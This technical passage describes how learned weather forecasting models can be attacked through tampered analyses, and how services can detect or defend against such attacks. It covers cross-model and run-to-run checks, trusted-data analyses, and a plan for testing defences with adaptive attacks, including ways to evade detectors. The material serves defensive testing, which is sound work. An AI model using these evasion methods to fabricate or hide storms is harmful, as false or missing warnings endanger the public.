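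The formula also shows a trade-off in choosing the second system. If its errors closely match those of the first, s is small and the threshold can be strict, but the attack is also more likely to shift both forecasts in the same way.

An attacker could change a storm track even more without being detected. If the errors of Pangu-Weather and the global physics-based models had been unrelated for Khanun, the positions they predicted would typically have been about 240 km apart. An attacker could have moved the predicted landfall to a different city without creating an unusual disagreement between the models.

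### Successive forecasts for the same time

A forecaster can also compare today's forecast for Friday with yesterday's. A fabricated storm would appear suddenly, and a hidden one would disappear, provided earlier forecasts had already shown it. This check works within a single model, and honest forecasts should change little from one run to the next. If a forecast makes full use of its data, its latest revision is unrelated to the error that remains, so the typical revision is

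√( e_old² − e_new² )

If an ideal forecast system's typical error falls from 2.2 °C at two and a half days to 2 °C at two days, its successive forecasts for the same time typically differ by only 0.9 °C. A threshold of four times that difference would miss about 36% of the 4 °C shifts, compared with 98% for the two-system check, whose four-fold threshold is 8 °C. Real forecasts change more from one run to the next.

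An attacker can avoid a sudden jump by building up the shift over several runs, and the link between successive analyses may make this easier. The forecaster should therefore also measure the total change since the first forecast for the same target time. If the typical error is 2.8 °C at four days, an untampered forecast would change by about 2 °C between four and two days ahead. A gradual shift of 4 °C is only twice that amount, so this check would probably not detect it.

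Blending successive runs limits the damage from a single altered analysis. The Met Office regional ensemble described by Sop Nkuiate and colleagues combines three members from each of six successive hourly runs, with equal weight, to reduce jumps between forecasts. If an attacker altered only the latest run, 15 of the 18 members would be unaffected. A service could combine runs of a learned model in the same way, although some of the forecasts would be slightly older.

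### An analysis built only from trusted observations

All the checks so far can fail if false readings reach both sides of the comparison. To prevent this, a service can make a second analysis from sources it controls or has good reason to trust, then run the same learned model from both analyses. The second analysis needs its own series of short forecasts, because those from the main system would carry earlier false readings into it.

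Imgrund and colleagues recommend using only trusted data for safety-critical purposes such as military and space operations. They accept that this may make forecasts less accurate and that an attacker might still compromise a trusted source unnoticed. They do not estimate the loss of accuracy, which would depend on whose data a weather service trusts. They count 49 satellites from American agencies, 14 from European ones and three from Chinese ones. A European service would keep 63 of these 66 satellites if it trusted the American ones, but only 14 if it trusted European satellites alone.

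The trusted forecast can be less accurate than the main one and still work as a check. If its typical temperature error were 2.5 °C instead of 2 °C, s would rise only from 2 to 2.3 °C. With a threshold of four times s, the service would miss about 2% of the 14 °C attacks, because none of the shift carries over to the trusted forecast. Using the trusted analysis for comparison also lets the service keep publishing the more accurate forecast.

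A service that does not know which operators to trust could make several analyses, each leaving out one operator's data, and compare the resulting forecasts. If one operator's data were false, only the forecast that left them out would be correct, so a majority vote or a median would give the wrong answer. If each analysis instead used only one group of sources, false data would affect only one forecast and the majority would be right, but every analysis would be less accurate. Either way, each extra analysis requires another run of data assimilation, which takes far more computing than a learned forecast.

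### What to do when a check fails

If the learned model predicts a gale over London and the physics-based model does not, the forecaster should save both forecasts and all their input data, then rerun the learned model from another centre's analysis. If the new run also predicts the gale, the difference probably comes from the models themselves, unless the same false readings reached both centres.

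If the gale disappears, the difference between the two analyses caused it. The forecaster can look for the specific cause by replacing parts of the suspect analysis with the other one, a region or a variable at a time. Each forecast takes a few minutes, so dozens of these tests can be run in a few hours. If the cause is a poorly observed storm over the Atlantic, ordinary uncertainty is a good explanation, but a faint pattern spread across the whole globe makes tampering more likely. In that case, the service should repeat the analysis, leaving out one suspect source at a time.

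The public may need a decision before these checks are finished. A protective measure that costs C and prevents a loss L is worthwhile if the probability of the event exceeds C/L. If the learned ensemble gives the gale an 80% chance, the physics-based one gives it 5% and the forecaster trusts them equally, the combined probability is a little over 40%. That justifies closing a flood barrier if closing it costs 5% of the damage it would prevent, but not an evacuation that costs half the loss it would prevent. The evacuation decision should wait for the next forecast if there is still time.

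## Testing a defence: adaptive attacks and the cost to forecast skill

An attacker who knows that a weather service filters its input or compares several models can design the perturbation to get past these defences. Rerunning the published GenCast attack on a defended model therefore shows only whether the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. A more useful test uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the perturbation against the model and the defence together.

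An attacker with a copy of a published model can practise attacks on it as often as necessary without the forecasting service noticing. The service can keep a few things secret, such as the random numbers it will draw for the next run, and a fair test withholds these from the attacker. But the service cannot measure how well it has kept the design of a defence secret, so it should not rely on that secrecy.

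### The record in image classification

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors for manipulated images and evaded all of them by changing the attack's objective. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that seven of nine recent defences relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, for example through a non-differentiable step or random choices. The classifiers were still vulnerable, but standard attacks could not find the inputs that fooled them. The researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly by approximating the missing gradients.

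Developers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences whose developers had already attempted such tests. They found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and concluded that testers have to tune the attack to each defence and cannot automate the process. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists adversarial training among the few defences that kept any advantage under adaptive attacks.

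A defence with a proven guarantee can still be defeated. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are larger than the guarantee covers but still look natural, and the defence then certifies the wrong answer. Similarly, a tight bound around a smoothed weather forecast does not show that the analysis behind it is genuine.

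Diffusion purification is hard to test because it is random and takes many steps. Nguyen and colleagues tested their purifier, NADD, with attacks that average gradients over its random noise. NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps instead of 1,000, so they could compute gradients through the whole process. A classifier using NADD correctly identified 44% of attacked ImageNet pictures, only two percentage points above the previous record. They claim that NADD does not rely on hidden gradients, yet they conjecture that extra noise helps by misleading attackers who depend on estimates from the diffusion model. If much of the benefit comes from that, an attacker who averages over more random draws could remove some of it.

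Athalye and colleagues listed results that suggest an attack has failed for technical reasons, not because the model is robust:

- A larger perturbation budget does no more damage.
- An attack with one gradient step does more damage than one with many.
- Random noise succeeds where a gradient attack fails.
- An attack that cannot see inside the model does better than one that can.
- An attack with no size limit still fails.

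Stronger attacks normally push an undefended weather model's forecast closer to the attacker's target. Deng and colleagues measured the remaining distance for a version of FourCastNet. In standardised units, it was 38 with random noise, 21 after one gradient step and 0.6 after many steps of the ALA attack. If a defence reversed that order, the tester should first suspect a fault in the attack.

### Adaptive tests of weather defences so far

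A limited search up to October 2026 found no weather-model defence that had passed a properly adaptive test. The closest attempt is a detector in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, which introduced Cyc-Attack, so the test on FABLE inputs is not the only detector test.

The researchers built the detector from clean GraphCast inputs for up to 285 tropical cyclones. For each of 11 weather variables, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns that account for 95% of the variation. The detector scores a new input by how much of each variable those patterns cannot reproduce, averaged over the variables. It flags the input if this score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores for clean inputs. The table shows the share of attacks detected in tests on ten cyclones.

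| Alarm threshold | ALA attack | Cyc-Attack | Cyc-Attack, detector tuned to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 100% | 30% | 80% |
| 98th percentile | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 99th percentile | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers tuned the detector by giving more weight to the variables that Cyc-Attack disturbs most. They learned the weights from nine cyclones and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each cyclone. The improvement is large, but with ten cases, a measured detection rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 97%. No clean input set off an alarm, but with only ten clean inputs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

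In this experiment, only the defender adapted to its opponent. An adaptive attacker could move the perturbation into variables with less weight or build it entirely from the patterns that the detector keeps. Because PCA is linear, the second approach would leave the score exactly unchanged. With at most 285 training inputs, the detector can keep no more than 284 patterns for each map it examines. Those might be too few to build a perturbation that moves a cyclone, but nobody seems to have tried.

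The earlier tests are also inadequate. Deng and colleagues did not include their three detectors in FABLE's objective, and Heinrich and colleagues tested their hardened wind-power network with attacks no stronger than those used in training.

### A test plan for a weather model

The tester should first specify the perturbation budget, which sets how far each variable may change relative to the standard deviation of the background error (σ_b), over what area, and in how many successive analyses. The budget should include a limit for single grid points. A range from 0.001σ_b to 1σ_b, roughly doubling at each step, covers both readings of the GenCast limit, except for the smallest perturbations under the literal reading.

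**Put the defence into the attacker's objective.** If x is the input, f the forecast model and A the quantity that falls as the forecast approaches the attacker's goal, an attack on a model with a purifier P should minimise

A( f(P(x + δ)) )

For a detector that sounds an alarm when its score s exceeds a threshold t, the attack should minimise

A( f(x + δ) ) + λ max(0, s(x + δ) − t)

The tester raises λ until the detector no longer flags the perturbation, then checks how much damage it still does. For a comparison between two models, s is the difference between their forecasts.

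Some defences contain rules with no useful derivative, such as a quality-control check that accepts or rejects a reading. The tester can train a neural network to imitate the rule and use the network's gradients to build the attack. Cyc-Attack does this for TempestExtremes, a rule-based program that finds cyclones in a forecast. The tester has to measure the final attack's success with the real program, because the imitation makes mistakes.

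If a defence draws random numbers, the gradient from one draw may mostly reflect those numbers, so the tester should average gradients over many draws. Averaging over m draws reduces the random part by a factor of √m. If the random part is ten times as large as the useful part, 100 draws make the two equal. The tester should keep doubling m until the attack stops improving, and should measure success on draws the attack has not used.

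**Testers should tune the attack until it stops improving.** Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast using momentum and gradually smaller steps, both routine refinements. Leaving these out reduced the change in forecast rain by 46%. When they also replaced their approximation of the denoising process with a simpler one, the attack kept only 18% of its original effect. A tester who used this cruder version on a defended model could easily credit the defence with an 82% reduction that came from the weaker attack.

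Numerical problems can also make a model look robust when it isn't. *Forecasting Fails* attacked FourCastNet, which had no defence. When the attack was restricted to near-surface temperature, the gradients at first grew out of control and the search did not converge. Limiting the size of the gradients and adjusting the step size fixed this, and the attack then succeeded.

Running the attack with larger budgets and more steps helps test whether its search works. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst possible damage cannot fall as the budget grows. The damage found also cannot fall with more steps if the tester keeps the best perturbation so far. Damage should normally rise with both until it levels off, and if it falls, the search has failed.

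An attack with no limit on its changes to the analysis should almost always succeed. For comparison, a tester can replace the whole analysis with a real one from two days before a past storm at the same place. If the model forecasts that storm but an unlimited attack cannot produce one, the tester needs a better attack.

**Tests should include attacks that do not use the defended model's gradients.** The easiest is to compute perturbations on the undefended model, or on a similar model such as GraphCast, and apply them to the defended one. If these perturbations do more damage than those computed on the defended model itself, the defended model's gradients are misleading.

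The tester can also estimate the gradient by changing the input in random directions and measuring how the forecast changes. In n dimensions, q such trials recover only about √(q/n) of the gradient's length, which is 1% for 1,000 trials and ten million input values. Limiting the search to a few dozen broad weather patterns makes it more practical. A failed search is still only weak evidence that the defence works, although a successful one does reveal a weakness. In the Cyc-Attack study, a method of this type produced none of its target tracks, even though it could alter GraphCast's forecasts directly.

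**Fabrication and concealment need separate tests.** Cyc-Attack removed Hurricane Zeta completely from GraphCast's forecast, but moving the hurricane was harder. When the target track was on average 755 km from the original, the old track disappeared but no new one formed. At 480 km, the new track matched only the first part of the target. At 240 and 180 km, the attack met the study's criterion for success. A defender who tested only the most distant target would have recorded a failed attack, even though the forecast no longer contained a hurricane.

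A test also needs enough targets, because even if none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. An attacker may be free to choose the city and date, so the tester should report the perturbation needed for the easiest 5% of targets as well as for the typical one. Cyc-Attack took about nine minutes per target on one A100 GPU. At that speed, 1,500 attacks would take about 220 GPU-hours, which most developers of weather models can afford.

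Each defence also needs particular attention to the part that an adaptive attacker is most likely to exploit.

| Defence | Most important test |
|---|---|
| Noise-augmented training | Many-step attacks with computed perturbations, instead of more random noise |
| Randomized smoothing | Gradients averaged over many noisy copies of the input |
| Adversarial training | More steps, larger budgets and different targets and lead times than in training |
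| Purification or an autoencoder | Gradients through the whole cleaner, with a search among states that it leaves unchanged |
| Anomaly detector | The detector's score in the attacker's objective, with the false-alarm rate fixed beforehand |
| Ensemble or cross-model check | One perturbation optimised against every forecast in the comparison, including slow shifts over several runs |
| Quality control or trusted observations | False observations run through data assimilation, instead of an altered analysis |

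### Measuring the cost to forecast skill

A test of a defence has to measure forecast skill as well as resistance to attack, because a model that always forecast the seasonal average would resist every attack but be useless. The tester therefore has to compare the skill of the defended and undefended models on unaltered analyses, using the same dates for both and a period that neither model trained on.

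The basic measurements are RMSE and, for ensembles, CRPS, calculated separately for each lead time. A cleaner adds error to the initial conditions, which may double the error of a six-hour forecast but hardly affect a ten-day one. A model trained to ignore small differences in the initial conditions may lose most of its skill at longer lead times, when those differences would have grown. An average over all lead times would combine these two effects. For ensembles, the tester should also check that the spread still matches the actual error, since a defence that makes the model less sensitive to its initial conditions can make the forecasts agree too closely.

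A defence can lower a model's RMSE by removing storms from its forecasts. Suppose a storm raises the wind by an amount a over some area. If a model forecasts the storm at full strength but so far east that the forecast and actual areas do not overlap, the squared error is a² where the storm occurs and a² where it was forecast, for a total of 2a². A forecast with no storm has a total of only a². Forecasters would much rather have the first forecast, because it warns them that a storm is coming.

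Averaging also hides the loss. If a defence removes a storm from a forecast and causes an error of 20 m/s at 20 of 65,160 grid points, that forecast's global RMSE rises by about 1.5% from a typical 2 m/s. If this happens in 40 of the year's 1,460 forecasts, the annual average rises by only about 0.04%.

Power spectra, which give the energy of each weather field at every wavelength, show whether a defence has blurred the forecast. At each wavelength, the tester divides the energy in the forecast by the energy in the analysis for the same time. If this ratio falls well below the undefended model's at short wavelengths, the defended forecast has lost detail. A ratio near one does not prove that the forecast is good, because random noise can supply the same energy, so the tester should also measure how closely the forecast waves match the real ones.

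Tropical cyclones should be compared separately. TempestExtremes can find them in both the defended and undefended models' forecasts, and the IBTrACS archive gives their observed positions every six hours. The tester should compare the defended model's tracks, lowest pressures and highest winds with the undefended model's on the same grid, because even undefended models tend to make strong cyclones too weak. The tester should also count missed cyclones separately, because if a defence weakens faint cyclones so much that TempestExtremes no longer finds them, they drop out of the average and the average intensity rises.

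For other extremes, it is tempting to score only the days when one occurred. That rewards a model for forecasting extremes every day, a trap that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A better score uses every day but counts only the part of the forecast above a threshold u:

∫ᵤ^∞ ( F(z) − 1[y ≤ z] )² dz

Here F(z) is the share of ensemble members at or below z, and the last term is 1 if the outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Without the lower limit u, this is the ordinary CRPS. Both false forecasts of gales and missed gales raise the score. If the models produce single forecasts instead of ensembles, the tester can compare how many gales each model correctly predicts when both issue the same number of false warnings.

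The last measurement is the growth of small changes. For a perturbation δ and a lead time, let

G = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

The tester calculates G for the learned model and for a physics-based model, using three kinds of perturbation: random samples of the analysis error, the patterns that grow fastest in the physics-based model, and the patterns the attack finds. A good defence reduces G for the attack patterns towards the physics-based value and leaves it nearly unchanged for the others. If G falls for all three, the defence has probably also made the model less sensitive to real weather. Selz and Craig found that learned models already amplify very small random errors too slowly, so the tester should also compare the defended model with the undefended one.

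### A worked example

The following service and its figures are hypothetical. The service fine-tunes its global model with adversarial training and adds a detector that compares each analysis with the short forecast. It runs the original and defended versions on five past years that contain 500 gales in its warning districts. It decides to plan for attacks of up to 0.07σ_b.

| Measurement | Undefended | Defended |
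|---|---|---|
| CRPS for wind, two days ahead | 0.80 m/s | 0.81 m/s |
| CRPS for wind, five days ahead | 1.30 m/s | 1.32 m/s |
| Gales forecast two days ahead, with equal numbers of false warnings | 360 of 500 | 330 of 500 |
| Average error in the central pressure of cyclones | 12 hPa too high | 15 hPa too high |
| Perturbation for a false gale, typical target, original attack | 0.04σ_b | 0.20σ_b |
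| Perturbation for a false gale, typical target, adaptive attack | 0.04σ_b | 0.08σ_b |
| Perturbation for a false gale, easiest 5% of targets, adaptive attack | 0.02σ_b | 0.05σ_b |
| Gales hidden without an alarm at 0.07σ_b, adaptive attack | 95% | 45% |
| False alarms a year | No detector | 12 |

The defence doubles the perturbation needed under the adaptive attack, whereas the original attack suggests a fivefold increase. The typical target now requires a perturbation slightly above the planned budget, but the easiest targets still require less, so an attacker who can choose the city and date can still create a false gale.

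The defended model's average scores are only 1 to 2% worse, but it misses six more gales a year. To check whether this difference is due to chance, the service looks at the gales that only one version forecast. Over five years, the undefended model alone caught 50 and the defended model alone caught 20. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time. After a single year, the split might have been 10 to 4, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the service needed the longer record.

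Suppose the service expects one attempt to hide a gale every ten years. The defence lowers the success rate from 95% to 45%, so it prevents an average of 0.05 hidden gales a year, but it also causes six more ordinary misses a year. Replacing the old model would be worthwhile only if a gale hidden by an attacker did more than 120 times as much harm as an ordinary missed one. That could be true of a major hurricane approaching a city, but hardly of a normal winter storm.

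The service can keep its ordinary skill by continuing to publish the undefended forecast while running the defended version and its detector alongside. It would then investigate whenever only one of the two versions forecasts a gale. An attacker would have to make both versions miss a gale that both would normally forecast, which should succeed at most 45% of the time if the tests found the strongest attacks. The extra work would include investigating disagreements between the two versions as well as the detector's 12 false alarms. The versions disagreed on 70 real gales in five years, or 14 a year, and they will also disagree on some forecast gales that never occur.

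The service chooses this arrangement if its forecasters can handle the extra investigations. Before relying on it, the service has to attack the pair together, because the attacker's objective has changed again.
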